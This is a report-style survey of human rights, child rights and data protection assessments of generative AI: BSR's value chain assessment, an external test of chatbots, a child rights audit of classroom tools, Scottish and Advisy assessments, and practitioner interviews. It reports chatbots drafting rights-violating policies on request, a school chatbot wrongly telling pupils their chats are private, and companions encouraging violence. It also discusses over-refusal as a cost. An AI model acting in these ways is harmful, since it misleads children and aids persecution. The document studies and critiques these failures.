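Generative AI has so many users that the number of people affected by a harm is nearly always very large, so this criterion does not help to rank harms. BSR found the other two criteria hard to judge in general terms because they depend on the situation. For example, a false statement about someone's criminal record may do much more damage in a letter to an employer than in a private chat. BSR usually also considers how likely a harm is in the near future, but it found this less informative for an entire value chain than for a specific product. It noted that people are certain to try to misuse generative AI and that many harmful outputs have already occurred.

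BSR acknowledges these limits, which follow from the scope it chose. The assessment can help a company decide what to look for and whom to contact, but the company still has to work out which of its own product's harms is worst.

BSR and the IAMA also treat benefits differently. At the end of an IAMA, the team weighs the interests that the algorithm serves against those it harms and decides which matter more. BSR explains that under the UN Guiding Principles, a company may not use the good its product does as a reason to leave a harm unaddressed. If a chatbot gave a million people useful health information and a few hundred people dangerous advice, a team using the IAMA could conclude that the benefits justify the remaining risk. By BSR's standard, the company would still have to address the dangerous advice.

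The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. Rights can conflict, and BSR lets a company restrict one to protect another if the restriction has a legitimate aim, is necessary and goes no further than it must. A filter that blocks all medical questions would probably fail that test. Still, BSR's rule helps prevent assessments in which a long list of benefits makes a serious harm look small.

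### Who has to put things right

A DPIA contains little about who should compensate people if the safeguards fail. BSR uses the Guiding Principles to answer this question. They distinguish three degrees of involvement. A company that causes a harm should stop it and provide a remedy. A company that contributes to a harm, for example by enabling or encouraging someone else to cause it, should end its contribution, press the others to act, and also provide a remedy. A company whose product is only linked to the harm through a business relationship has no duty to provide a remedy, though it should consider using its influence.

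In the invented housing benefit case, suppose the agency sends a letter that gives the wrong legal reason, and the recipient misses the deadline to object. The agency has caused the harm. The company that built the chatbot has arguably contributed to the harm if it advertised the product for legal correspondence. The developer of the underlying model may only be linked to the harm. Each has an incentive to argue that it belongs in a weaker category, and the recipient cannot find out who is right.

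BSR proposes a single point of contact to coordinate the remedy and deal with the person affected, so that people don't have to learn how the industry works before they can complain. The contact would not determine who pays. BSR acknowledges that a company's degree of involvement varies with the situation, and the Principles do not bind companies, so who pays would depend on contracts and courts.

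BSR also concludes that comprehensive safeguards at the level of the foundation model "may not be possible or appropriate", because content can be harmful in one setting and acceptable in another. Hospital staff may need a description of how a poison works, for example, but the same description could help someone commit a poisoning. This is true of much content, but the conclusion also suits model developers, and BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The argument does not apply to material that is acceptable nowhere, such as sexual images of children. The model's developer is the obvious party to act against such material, since its safeguards would reach every product that uses the model.

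### What developers have published

BSR has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments of technology products, company procedures and business operations, including several of generative AI products. Very little of this work is public. When BSR published its value chain assessment, it wrote that few human rights assessments of AI had appeared in full. It gave the example of Microsoft's assessment of its business cloud and AI services, a much wider subject than a single chatbot or image generator.

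Together with the similar remark in BSR's guide, this suggests that none of the large developers had published a complete HRIA of a generative AI product by early 2025. It is unclear whether any has done so since. A company may have good reasons for keeping parts of an assessment private, such as details that would help people get round its safeguards, but it could remove those parts and publish the rest. Companies can choose to publish even on sensitive subjects, as Meta did when it allowed the publication of BSR's long assessment of the company's plans for end-to-end encryption.

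The secrecy makes HRIAs harder to evaluate than DPIAs. A regulator can demand a DPIA, as the ICO did in Snap's case, but no regulator has a general duty to review voluntary HRIAs. If a developer rated a harm as unlikely and it then happened to thousands of people, outsiders could not find out about the rating. Other companies also cannot learn from the work, which BSR itself regrets.

### Putting human rights questions to the models

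Outsiders can test a public chatbot without the company's permission. In October 2026 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom reported in *Nieuw onderzoek laat zien* on a test by a group called Aithos. Aithos put eight scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek, Mistral and Kimi. Bits of Freedom gives the example of a request to remove all Muslim children from mainstream education. Aithos concluded that generative AI models will knowingly violate human rights if asked.

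The test addresses deliberate misuse, which the other methods handle badly. In an IAMA, officials state what they want to achieve and consider whether it could harm anyone. A government that intends to persecute a minority will not fill in the form honestly, if at all. It then matters whether the model will help, and the only way to find out is to try it. BSR recognises misuse as a certainty, but its broad assessment does not measure how particular models respond to it.

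The conclusion needs some qualification. Officials would still have to carry out a discriminatory policy drafted by a chatbot before any child was taken out of school, and they could write the policy without AI. The chatbot does harm by making persecution quicker and cheaper, and by replacing a civil servant who might have refused to write the policy. "Knowingly" is also a strong word for software. A model may be able to explain that a measure breaches human rights and still draft it, which is worrying whatever the model does or doesn't know.

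Eight scenarios are a small sample of the ways a state can violate rights, and developers change their models often. A higher refusal rate is also not always better. A lawyer preparing a training exercise might have a good reason to ask for a draft of an unlawful policy, and a model that refused every request about religion and schools would not help people who want to protect the children affected. A fair test would include legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones, and would count both the harmful requests a model fulfils and the legitimate ones it refuses.

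Tests of this kind could fill a gap in the IAMA. A ministry cannot inspect a model's training data, but it could run a shared set of human rights scenarios on several models before choosing one, and repeat them after each update. The ministry would still need to assess its own use of the model, because the tests don't cover its staff, its files or the people who depend on its decisions.

### Is due diligence enough?

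BSR makes a reasonable case for due diligence. Many AI companies have their own ethical principles, such as fairness or transparency, and each company interprets them differently. Human rights have agreed definitions, and UN bodies have spent decades working out how to apply them and what to do when they conflict. Companies in many industries already have experience with the Guiding Principles. BSR also reports that people who work on responsible AI have found the method significantly helpful, though BSR earns its income by advising such people.

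Critics can still object that due diligence comes too late. The title of Amnesty International's critique, *Unlawful by design*, places the fault in how companies build these systems. If so, an assessor who reviews a finished product and recommends safeguards for each use will not fix the main problem. For example, if a developer trained its model on personal data it had no right to collect, a better filter or a clearer notice does not make the collection lawful.

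BSR's own findings partly support this argument. BSR points out that a developer that has used an invasive or unrepresentative dataset may have to retrain its model to correct the mistake, which is expensive, so it wants developers to press their data suppliers early. For the same reason, even a careful HRIA can do little about the data if it is carried out shortly before launch.

In principle, due diligence can be stricter. A developer that took the Guiding Principles seriously could decide to discard a dataset, drop a feature or not release a model. Some developers may have done so after a confidential assessment, in which case BSR's method works better than its critics can see. But the companies ask the public to take this on trust. A published HRIA that led a developer to give up something valuable would be much better evidence that due diligence works than the number of assessments BSR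 has completed.

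## Child rights audits of chatbots and classroom tools

*A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025) examined Copilot and four other tools against the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The three researchers work with the Digital Futures for Children centre, which the London School of Economics runs with the campaign group 5Rights Foundation. The audit points out that SURF assessed Copilot only for adult users, but some British pupils were using it.

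Their audit differs from a normal child rights impact assessment (CRIA), because the auditors came from outside and the tools were already in use.

### How the auditors worked

The auditors chose the tools after talking to teachers and other experts, and looked for products with enough existing evidence to check the companies' claims:

- Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. It is mainly for entertainment, but some pupils use it for creative writing, language practice or emotional support.
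- Grammarly corrects and rewrites text, and also offers a detector for AI-written work.
- MagicSchool AI has over 80 tools for teachers and over 50 for students, including chatbots.
- Microsoft Copilot is the office assistant that SURF had assessed.
- Mind's Eye, made by Smartbox, turns words into pictures for disabled people who find it hard to draw or type. Some users select the words with their eyes.

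The auditors compared the companies' privacy policies and marketing with the Convention, General Comment 25 and UK data protection law. They also opened accounts as children of different ages and used the products as a pupil would. They ran Ghostery in the browser, a program that shows which companies' trackers are active on a web page. On two of the tools, they posed as a child in distress and recorded the chatbot's replies.

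They ran the checks in December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated them in August 2025. They also consulted 16 experts and held a workshop with 14- to 21-year-olds.

### Trackers and helplines

The most serious findings from the auditors' own tests concern MagicSchool. They opened an account as a 12-year-old and found all cookies switched on by default, including those for advertising and analytics, although the company had promised otherwise in its privacy policy. The consent screen highlighted "Accept all" in purple. Using Ghostery, a tracker-detection tool, they found trackers from Amazon, Google Ads and Intercom, among others. A child who followed a teacher's link to do homework saw no privacy policy and had no choice of settings beforehand.

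The auditors then clicked on Intercom in Ghostery to see what else it was connected to, and found advertisers for erotic and "friend finder" websites. They concluded that these advertisers were tracking the child. This evidence is weaker, because a link between Intercom and an adult website doesn't prove that the website received data about the child. It may only mean that the website uses Intercom too. The auditors themselves warn that Ghostery gives a limited view of what trackers do. The default advertising cookies are a serious problem even without this link.

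*Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), LSE's press release about the audit, opens by naming Grammarly and Character.AI as examples of apps on which adult-content advertisers track young users. The audit itself reported such tracking only for MagicSchool.

When the auditors posed as a British child with suicidal thoughts, MagicSchool's student support chatbot gave only American emergency contacts. In a later test, it refused to engage until they had tried several times, and it gave British numbers only after the "child" corrected it. It also told a pupil that their conversations were private, although schools can read them. But teachers received no alert when a child asked for urgent help, and would have had to find the message by looking through summaries.

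Grammarly's chatbot did much better in a similar test, giving UK emergency numbers and advising the child to speak to a trusted adult. The auditors could not determine whether Grammarly tells parents or schools about such conversations.

The auditors were more critical of Grammarly's handling of data. A child's account showed a Grammarly advertisement on the ChatGPT website after the auditors had opted out of tracking. Marketing trackers were also active on an education account, despite the company's promise not to use student data commercially. An account opened in Türkiye let Grammarly use the child's data for training and product improvement by default. That setting stayed on after the child moved to the UK, leaving the child with less protection than a classmate who had signed up there.

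### False facts and second-hand evidence

The press office also said that chatbots had taught children "false facts". The claim came from earlier accounts by educators, who had seen Character.AI's characters confuse fictional people with real authors. Most of the other evidence on Character.AI is also second-hand, including reports of emotional dependency and the lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In their own walkthrough, the auditors found no setting that let a child refuse commercial uses of their data, and no suitable way for a child to report a problem and get help.

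For Copilot, the auditors relied heavily on SURF's first DPIA, though they mistakenly credit SURF's advice against using Copilot to the Dutch data protection authority. They also checked for trackers and found Google's advertising tracker active when a child visited the Copilot website. A pupil who opens Copilot inside Word may not encounter the same trackers, and the auditors acknowledge that they could not tell how the education version handles data.

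They also found that Microsoft announced in May 2025 that Copilot would become available from age 13, but published no CRIA or record of consulting children.

Mind's Eye runs only as an app, so the auditors couldn't use Ghostery on it. They criticised Smartbox's privacy policy because it lets the company share children's data with related companies in the EU and the United States but doesn't explain why. Their examples of bad output came from an earlier research project in schools. In one, a boy looking for "kick" was offered only "kill" and "kiss", which dampened his enthusiasm. Such failures are serious for a child who communicates mainly through the tool.

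### Benefits and children's participation

The same school project produced some of the best evidence of benefit in the audit. Teenagers with complex needs said that Mind's Eye let them express their interests and aspirations and play with ideas about who they were. Few took part, but the evidence came directly from children and was about the product itself.

Evidence for the other tools was thinner. Some studies found that Grammarly helps people write in a second language, but most of the research involved university students and older features. MagicSchool advertises a 28% improvement in pupils meeting literacy expectations in one American school district. The auditors found no study behind the figure and no explanation of how it was measured. Teachers report that Copilot saves them time, but that isn't evidence of whether pupils learn more.

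The auditors wrote in their summary that children's perspectives were "largely excluded" from the design, governance and evaluation of the tools. But in their table of results, they rated all five tools "not enough evidence" on the right to be heard, because they had found little public sign that the companies consulted children. A company could have consulted them without publishing the results.

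The full table rates each of the five tools on 18 rights or groups of rights, for a total of 90 ratings. The auditors judged 28 as clearly infringed or not realised, 23 as at risk and only four as clearly supported. They did not have enough evidence to judge the other 35. All five tools failed on privacy, protection from exploitation, access to remedies and helping children to know their rights.

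### How much weight the audit can bear

Five tools cannot represent everything schools use, and the auditors call their results indicative. They do not report how many times they repeated each test conversation, so nobody can calculate how often MagicSchool would have given a British child the wrong number. Their screenshots capture a few moments on particular devices. The auditors had no access to company records, which could have shown what data the trackers sent, what complaints children had made and whether anyone had written an adequate DPIA.

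5Rights also funded the work and supported legal changes that the House of Lords was about to debate when the results came out. This may explain why the press release emphasised the adult websites, but it doesn't make the tests wrong.

The auditors published no replies from the companies, and it is unclear whether any of the five has responded publicly. MagicSchool could settle part of the dispute by showing what data it sent to Intercom. Its website instead advertises a 93% privacy rating from the American organisation Common Sense Media. Common Sense Media (2025) separately assessed AI teaching assistants, including MagicSchool, and found moderate risks when schools use them without proper training and oversight.

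Education Week (2026) reports that Microsoft has since made an agreement with an American teachers' union that rules out using student data to train AI models, apart from specific safety-related data. The agreement was not a response to the audit and does not establish what happens to student data in British schools.

### The follow-up on the design code

The same researchers examined the five tools more closely against the ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code. *(Un)fairness by design*, published in MediaLaws, reports that none fully conformed to the code's 15 standards. It gives no dates for any new tests.

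The researchers' main argument is about fairness, which data protection law requires but does not define in detail. A company can have a legal basis for using a child's data and explain it in simple language, yet still use the data in ways the child would not expect. They therefore look at default settings, buttons that steer children towards a choice, and whether the child can refuse. A pupil can't easily turn down a tool that the teacher has set for homework, so consent offers little protection there.

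The follow-up also corrected some of the earlier ratings. In August 2025 the auditors had failed all five tools on geolocation. They now say there is too little public information to judge any of them. They had also failed all five on the standard for connected toys and devices, although none of the products is a toy. They have changed four of those ratings to "insufficient information", and now give four of the tools the same rating on the standard for DPIAs. The new table is still provisional. The changes are sensible, but they show that the first version sometimes counted missing information as a breach.

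### What a DPIA would have missed

Many of the audit's findings belong in any competent DPIA. Others matter only because the auditors began with children's rights.

| Finding | Would a DPIA have to cover it? | What the Convention adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising cookies on by default | Yes | Protection from commercial exploitation |
| A chatbot wrongly calls conversations private | Yes | The child's dignity and willingness to seek help |
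| An AI detector wrongly flags a pupil's essay | Yes, as inaccurate data about the pupil | The effect on education and trust in teachers |
| A British child gets American helplines | Arguable | The rights to health and protection |
| An art tool suggests "kill" for "kick" | Probably not | Expression and the rights of disabled children |
| No good evidence that pupils learn more | Only when judging necessity | The right to education |
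| Environmental cost of generative AI | No | Education should foster respect for nature |

Wrong helpline numbers are the hardest case for a DPIA. A company can take a broad view of what to assess, as Snap did when it included harmful answers and loneliness among teenagers in its final DPIA for My AI. But another company could argue that a wrong phone number is a fault in the product, not a harm from its use of personal data. An assessor using the Convention can address the problem without settling that question.

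The Convention also leads the auditors to consider what children lose when they are protected. Banning them from Character.AI would prevent some harm, but it would also stop them from using it to write stories or practise a language. The auditors point out that restrictions on children's expression should be lawful, necessary and proportionate. They treat all the rights as connected and equal, which helps them notice such conflicts but does little to help a school decide what to do about them.

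### Scotland assesses its guidance for schools

The Scottish Parliament's *United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act* (2024) requires ministers to publish a child rights assessment for strategic decisions about children. In January 2026, officials signed off an assessment of new, non-binding guidance on AI in schools. That assessment, the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education* (2026), shows how criticism changed the guidance.

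They used four published studies, including the five-tool audit, as well as discussions with 70 people aged 7 to 25. They also sent a draft to Scotland's Children and Young People's Commissioner, the charity Children's Parliament, teaching bodies and others. The Scottish Government lists these main changes:

- It removed references to chatbots after the commissioner raised concerns about them.
- It added an answer to the question of what happens if a child objects to using AI.
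- It mentioned the environmental impact of AI and put more emphasis on human teachers, two subjects that children had raised.
- It made clear throughout that schools should consult children and provide information in language they understand.
- It strengthened the references to children's rights in Scots law and to teachers' need to understand new risks.

This is a rare public record of what an assessment changed, but two of the changes achieve less than they seem to. The guidance no longer mentions chatbots, so it does not encourage schools to use them, but it also gives teachers no specific advice about a technology their pupils will use anyway. The other change entitles a child who objects to AI to a hearing under the school's policy, but not to an alternative. Teenagers in one of the studies had asked to be able to opt out without falling behind.

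The Scottish Government expected the guidance to benefit rights under 12 articles of the Convention and concluded that "No negative impacts have been identified." This is understandable because officials were assessing the guidance, not the AI tools, and guidance that calls for safety and privacy is probably better than none. But they did not consider that the document's examples of acceptable uses could encourage hesitant schools to adopt AI.

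The officials also wrote that no gaps in the evidence prevented them from judging the impact, but the auditors they cited had found little independent evidence on how these tools affect children's learning. This gap matters less for a set of principles than for a particular product, but it should have made the officials more cautious.

5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures* highlights the audit as one of "only four pieces of evidence" behind the assessment. Those four were published studies, and the assessment also drew on consultations. The officials cited the audit's findings on tracking as a general reason to have guidance, but did not link any of the listed changes specifically to the trackers or helplines.

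Work on the guidance had begun in June 2025, five months before the assessment. Yuen (2026) explains in *External review of Scottish Government Child Rights and Wellbeing Impact Assessments (CRWIAs)* that when an assessment starts late, officials may only be able to record effects that they can no longer change. In this case they could still revise the draft. Yuen's organisation, the children's rights alliance Together, reviewed ten Scottish assessments and found that none explained how children could hold the government to account if a policy harmed their rights. The AI assessment, which may or may not have been among the ten, doesn't explain this either.

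### Advisy, a chatbot for young activists

Child Rights Connect, a network of children's rights organisations, assessed its own chatbot, Advisy, which answers questions from child human rights defenders, meaning children who campaign for rights or document abuses. Anyone can use Advisy without an account. The assessment, an annex to the network's *Child Protection Policy* (2026), describes 25 risks and the safeguards for each. It covers much of what a CRIA would, although it is a child protection document and does not go through the Convention article by article.

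A standard chatbot might tell a frightened child to contact the police or a trusted adult. If the police are following the child because of a protest, that advice could make things worse. Advisy's makers therefore instruct it to distinguish threats from ordinary distress and to offer contact with Child Rights Connect. They also recognise that a child's language, location and the abuses they describe can together identify them, even if they don't give a name.

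Some safeguards conflict with others. Advisy doesn't ask children which country they are in, because the answer could help someone identify them. So it can't adapt legal information to the country, and a child might rely on a right to protest that local police do not respect. To address this, its makers use international standards, attach a warning to every legal answer and tell children to check with a local organisation before they act.

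Advisy's greatest weakness is in emergencies. It can give a child in immediate danger a short safety message and an email address, but it cannot alert anyone, so the child would have to email and wait for a reply. Staff review conversations every three weeks. They openly admit these limits and say that children must know the chatbot cannot call for help, which is more honest than MagicSchool's assurance of privacy.

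Child Rights Connect also has little control over the technology, because Advisy runs on a commercial platform, Chatbase, and uses an OpenAI model. If either company changes something, a safeguard may stop working. The staff plan to repeat their tests of crisis answers, warnings and important languages whenever they learn of an update. Any organisation that buys a chatbot could do the same.

The document has several faults:

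- Staff do not rate the likelihood or severity of the 25 risks, or say how much risk remains after the safeguards.
- They do not describe any consultation with children about the assessment.
- They give both 30 days and three weeks as the time after which they delete conversations. Children who fear arrest need to know which is correct.
- They write that the chatbot cannot generate information from its general training. That is too strong, since a language model still composes the answers, and the staff themselves plan to check for invented organisations.

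It is also hard to tell what the assessment changed. Advisy has useful features, such as a button that closes the chat quickly and a guide for children to read first, but the staff do not provide an earlier version for comparison. They also list existing features alongside things they still intend to check or consider.

### What a CRIA of a chatbot should examine

Child Rights Connect based its work on version 3.0 of UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, from December 2025. According to an unofficial blog post, XUNICEF News and Views' *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025), the new version covers AI companions, sexual abuse images, environmental effects, armed conflict and child labour in the supply chain. Several of these issues affect children who never use the product. Advisy's makers also cite the guidance for the rule that nobody should intentionally design a chatbot to create emotional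 dependency.

In June 2026, UNICEF returned to AI companions with *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), which presents recommendations for businesses and a policy brief that compares regulation in six jurisdictions. UNICEF wants governments and companies to prevent harm instead of reacting to it, and notes that developers and deployers will need different recommendations. In an earlier article, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, Firmino and Vosloo (2025) described reports of companions that encouraged violence against parents or dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

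Taken together with the audit and the Advisy assessment, this material suggests that a CRIA of a chatbot should answer at least these questions:

1. Does the design encourage attachment? Assessors should look at simulated friendship, memory of earlier chats and what the chatbot does when a child tries to leave.
2. What happens when a child is in danger? Tests should cover each country and major language, and cases in which a parent or official is the threat.
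3. Does the child understand who can read the conversation, and will anyone actually read it in time to help?
4. Did the companies harm children while making the product, for example through child labour or abusive images in the training data?
5. Does the product help children enough to justify the risks, compared with a book, a teacher or a simpler program?
6. Where can a child complain, and which company can fix the problem?

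The question about danger applies to more than specialist products such as Advisy. UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026) estimates from ten countries' data that more than two million children, or one in ten, turn to AI for advice about things that worry them. A homework chatbot will receive some of those questions even if its makers didn't intend it to.

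### What children add to an assessment

An adult posing as a child can check a helpline number, but may not know how children normally use the product. Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey (2025) studied this in *Children's rights in the age of generative AI*. They and their local partners interviewed children in Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand, aged 13 to 17 according to Media and Learning's *RIGHTS.AI research project*.

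LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025) reports that the children who took part mostly used free versions of AI tools, which had weaker safeguards and collected a lot of data. Many also had unreliable internet access or struggled with the language, and few had guidance from adults. An assessor who tests the paid version in English on a fast connection would miss these problems. The children noticed linguistic, cultural and racial bias, and asked for better language support, privacy controls and more reliable information about risks.

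Jamai, a 17-year-old in Kenya, described responsibility as a triangle in which parents, government and developers each have a part. This view is a useful objection to assessments that end by telling parents or teachers to supervise more closely.

Consultation can also reveal priorities that adults would not have chosen. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) reports that UNICEF researchers had not planned to focus on AI when they asked children in seven countries about their best interests online, but AI came up in all seven. At the workshop for the five-tool audit, the fear of being falsely accused of cheating was among the first things participants mentioned. In Scotland, officials added the environment to the guidance because children were concerned about it.

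However, children cannot report problems they don't notice. Many of those interviewed in the four countries did not know their rights to privacy and safety, and the workshop participants found it hard to recognise AI already built into school systems. Interviews would not have uncovered MagicSchool's advertising cookies, for example.

Assessors could combine the two methods by asking pupils what they would tell a chatbot, and in which language and words, then testing the chatbot with those messages. A frightened 13-year-old may never type the word "suicide", so an assessor needs to know how the chatbot responds to the words the child would use instead.

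## What the people who carry out assessments report

Organisations choose what to write in an assessment, and the finished document seldom shows who did the work, how they arrived at a rating or whether anyone put the promised safeguards in place. Researchers have asked the people involved about this in a few small interview studies. Most of these studies are about data protection or AI in general, and few of their findings concern generative AI specifically.

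### How privacy professionals work

The most recent study, *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, October 2026), describes interviews with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, held between February and April 2025. Nineteen were based in Europe. The interviews covered what participants think an assessment is for, how they carry one out, and how new laws such as the AI Act might change the work. Some carry out privacy impact assessments, which are older and less regulated than DPIAs, and many considered the two much the same in practice.

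The interviewees were lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers with between 4 and 29 years of experience, and several had done more than 100 assessments. The researchers found them through their own contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. Organisations without such specialists probably do less than these people describe.

Half of the interviewees start with a threshold assessment, a short questionnaire to determine whether a project needs a full DPIA. Nine check the project against triggers, such as those in the GDPR or on regulators' lists. Two warned that if the questionnaire only asks whether a project uses personal data, someone who doesn't understand the project may answer no, and the assessment ends there. A team buying a chatbot could easily make this mistake, because the product may not ask for any personal data even though staff will type it in.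 One of the two interviewees preferred to ask about specific kinds of data, such as names or biometric data.

Five respondents said that organisations often treat the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as an afterthought. When the assessment is done late, the product is harder to change, and the DPIA mainly records decisions already made.

Practitioners have no standard way of carrying out assessments. Fourteen interviewees had developed their own methods, and their tools ranged from Excel sheets to software from the French data protection regulator. Some organisations bring together lawyers, engineers and managers, but one consultant estimated that in 99% of cases a single person has all the data protection duties.

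The people whose data are at stake rarely take part in assessments. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed this, 11 said they seldom or never involved these people, and five said they did. Six treated the employee council as these people's representative. Reasons for leaving people out included cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in involving them. The GDPR's loose wording on consultation makes consultation easy to skip.

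### Ratings and safeguards

Twenty-two interviewees explained how they identify risks. Half rely on brainstorming, discussion or their own experience. Seven start from possible harms to people, and five from the principles of the GDPR, such as collecting no more data than necessary. Some then score likelihood and impact from one to five and multiply the two, as the ICO's team did for its Copilot pilot. Others doubted that scoring achieves much. One said the scores do not necessarily add meaningful precision, and another prefers to ask what the worst case would be.

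Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criterion for deciding whether a finished DPIA was good enough. Nine checked whether it was complete. An American privacy engineer who had done more than 300 assessments said that, without testing, it was very hard to know whether the answers were accurate. The engineer now prefers threat modelling, in which a team works through the ways a system could fail or be misused.

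The weakest part of the process may be what happens after the assessment. Eleven interviewees discussed whether they check that an organisation has introduced the safeguards in its DPIA. Six follow up, a seventh had negotiated the right to send in independent auditors, and the other four could see little or none of the work, or had no part in it. The residual risk rating depends on those safeguards, so if nobody checks them, the rating is only a forecast, as NHS England's rating for outdated access rights partly was.

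Six interviewees said that organisations do not review DPIAs once they are complete. One consultant recommends a review every four or five months, but finds that clients consider the job done and forget about it. If a chatbot's developer keeps changing the model, the organisation's assessment could describe a version that is no longer in use.

Only three interviewees discussed the duty to consult the regulator about a high residual risk. Another wanted a binding and reasonable deadline for regulators to answer, because staff shortages cause long delays. Such delays can happen despite the GDPR's eight-week limit, because regulators can extend or pause it.

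Eleven interviewees also mentioned compliance and governance as benefits, and eight said that a DPIA shows managers what their organisation is doing. This helps because a company cannot control a use of data that it doesn't know about. Nine said that a DPIA helps to identify and reduce risks to the people concerned. But a common complaint was that organisations think mainly about risks to themselves, such as fines, and too little about risks to other people.

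### What they say about AI

Wairimu and colleagues asked about AI in general and did not report separate results for chatbots or image generators. Most interviewees expected the AI Act to influence DPIAs. A few disagreed, saying that the GDPR already requires an assessment when a new technology creates a high risk.

Some of the practical problems that assessors report clearly apply to generative AI. Developers want a great deal of data to train a model, while the GDPR requires them to use no more than they need. One adviser deals with this conflict by asking whether the data are necessary and proportionate, and stops the project if the overall risk is too high. Another says that companies have already collected the data for the large models and nobody can undo that, so an organisation should concentrate on reducing privacy risks and training its staff. This is realistic for a buyer, but if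 every buyer reasons this way, no buyer will assess whether the collection was justified.

Buyers also depend on suppliers' paperwork. One lawyer welcomed the DPIAs that very large suppliers provide, because they save customers time. An American consultant said suppliers' assessments are often deliberately vague, which makes it hard to hold a supplier to anything in them. An adviser in the Netherlands described "umbrella" DPIAs, which let a central team negotiate with a cloud provider. No single organisation then has to act as the controller, which a regulator could fine. The Dutch assessment of Copilot took a similar approach.

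Five of the 26 had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Sixteen were unfamiliar with it or had never done one, and five did not say. The low number is unsurprising, since the duty to do one did not yet apply and still doesn't. Those who discussed FRIAs complained that there was no accepted method and feared "assessment fatigue", in which staff fill in form after form with less and less care. Eight talked about combining the FRIA with the DPIA, partly to save money. One researcher raised the more basic difficulty that a deployer has to do the FRIA but may be unable to fix a problem in a system that a much more powerful provider built.

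### The rights that developers and users miss

A combined assessment works only if the people doing it know which rights to look for. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), suggests that many do not. The agency held 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025 in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with people whose organisations were both, and twelve with outside experts or people who had formerly worked on the systems. It asked interviewees when a system counts as high-risk, how they assess risks to people's rights, and what guidance they need.

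The study covers AI systems in areas that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and most of those systems are not generative. They include software that ranks job applicants, scores children's reading or estimates whether a complaint to the police is false.

None of the providers and deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. They were more aware of discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a similar report in 2020, but usually dealt with it informally. In four of the five areas, no provider or deployer mentioned the right most closely connected with their work.

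| Area and number of provider and deployer interviews | What they did raise | Right that nobody mentioned | How a system could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education (5) | Bias, privacy, children with disabilities | Education | A wrong reading score puts a child at the wrong level |
| Employment (4) | Bias by gender, age or ethnicity; privacy | Freedom to choose an occupation and to work | A recruitment tool disadvantages people from other EU countries |
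| Law enforcement (3) | Bias, which one deployer said audits had ruled out | Presumption of innocence and the right to a defence | Software labels someone a fraudster |
| Public benefits (8) | Bias, privacy, groups such as older people | Social security and social assistance | An office wrongly refuses a benefit |

The gap was similar in the fifth area, asylum. A provider of software that identifies dialects to help determine where asylum seekers come from saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later in the interview acknowledged that the result might influence the decision. An expert explained that if the software gets the dialect wrong, officials may assume that the applicant is lying.

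People can recognise a harm without naming the right it affects. Several interviewees in education knew that their software could misjudge a child's reading, and one provider in public benefits mentioned that people could lose income. The gap is therefore partly one of vocabulary, but vocabulary affects what an assessor looks at next. An assessor who thinks of a wrong score as a technical error will try to improve the software's accuracy, while one who thinks about the right to education may also ask whether the school uses the score to place children and how a parent can challenge it. One deployer sent parents a letter describing the AI's analyses as "completely objective", and there was no formal way to complain about the results.

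Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, usually by a person who could overrule the software. FRA warns that people tend to trust a computer's output too much, and it was mostly unclear whether anyone had tested the safeguards. One employer had measured gender and age bias in its recruitment system, which made staff more aware of the issue but did not change any process or policy.

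### The part that concerns generative AI

In the agency's study, the tool closest to an office assistant transcribes and summarises conversations between applicants for public benefits and their case workers. Interviewees pointed out that transcription may be less accurate for people whose disability affects their voice. Such an error could easily end up in the applicant's file.

The transcription tool also shows how a generative AI product can avoid a FRIA. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system in a high-risk area does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a preparatory or narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself, but systems that profile people are never exempt. Two people working on the tool considered it high-risk because it would contribute to decisions. Interviewees who worked on other systems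 argued that theirs might be exempt because a person made the final decision.

A provider could make the same argument about summaries, but it would be weak. If a summary leaves out that an applicant cares for a disabled parent, the case worker may refuse the benefit in good faith. A human has made the decision, but the software's omission has influenced it. If the provider still claims the exemption, the benefits office has no duty to carry out a FRIA.

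One interviewee wanted a traffic-light system to show public bodies which large language models were safe. This would certainly save small organisations work, but a single colour for each model would hide the differences between its uses, which teams should assess separately under the new IAMA guidance.

### What happened when Dutch officials used the IAMA

The Netherlands has more experience than most countries with human rights assessments of algorithms, because public bodies there have used the IAMA since 2021. Blijden and colleagues summarise a 2024 report, *IAMA in actie*, on 15 projects that researchers examined between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. Some of the algorithms were in use, some were under development and some did not exist yet.

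Participants were sceptical beforehand but pleasantly surprised afterwards. They found the IAMA useful for starting a conversation and learning from colleagues in other fields, but also long and hard to schedule. They had trouble choosing a suitable case and defining the assessment's purpose, and often did not know when an answer was good enough. FRA, which also cites the project, adds that some of the organisations lacked the necessary expertise.

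The researchers were partly trying to encourage public bodies to use the IAMA, which is a reason for some caution about its warm reception. A group can also enjoy the discussion without changing the algorithm afterwards.

In their 2026 evaluation for the interior ministry, Blijden and colleagues read completed forms as well as interviewing people. They collected ten IAMAs from five public bodies and rated all 570 answers. They counted an answer as complete if it covered every element of the question and gave reasons, and as sufficient if it covered the main elements only briefly. The table shows the results for each part of the form in rounded percentages.

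| Part of the IAMA | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and conditions | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
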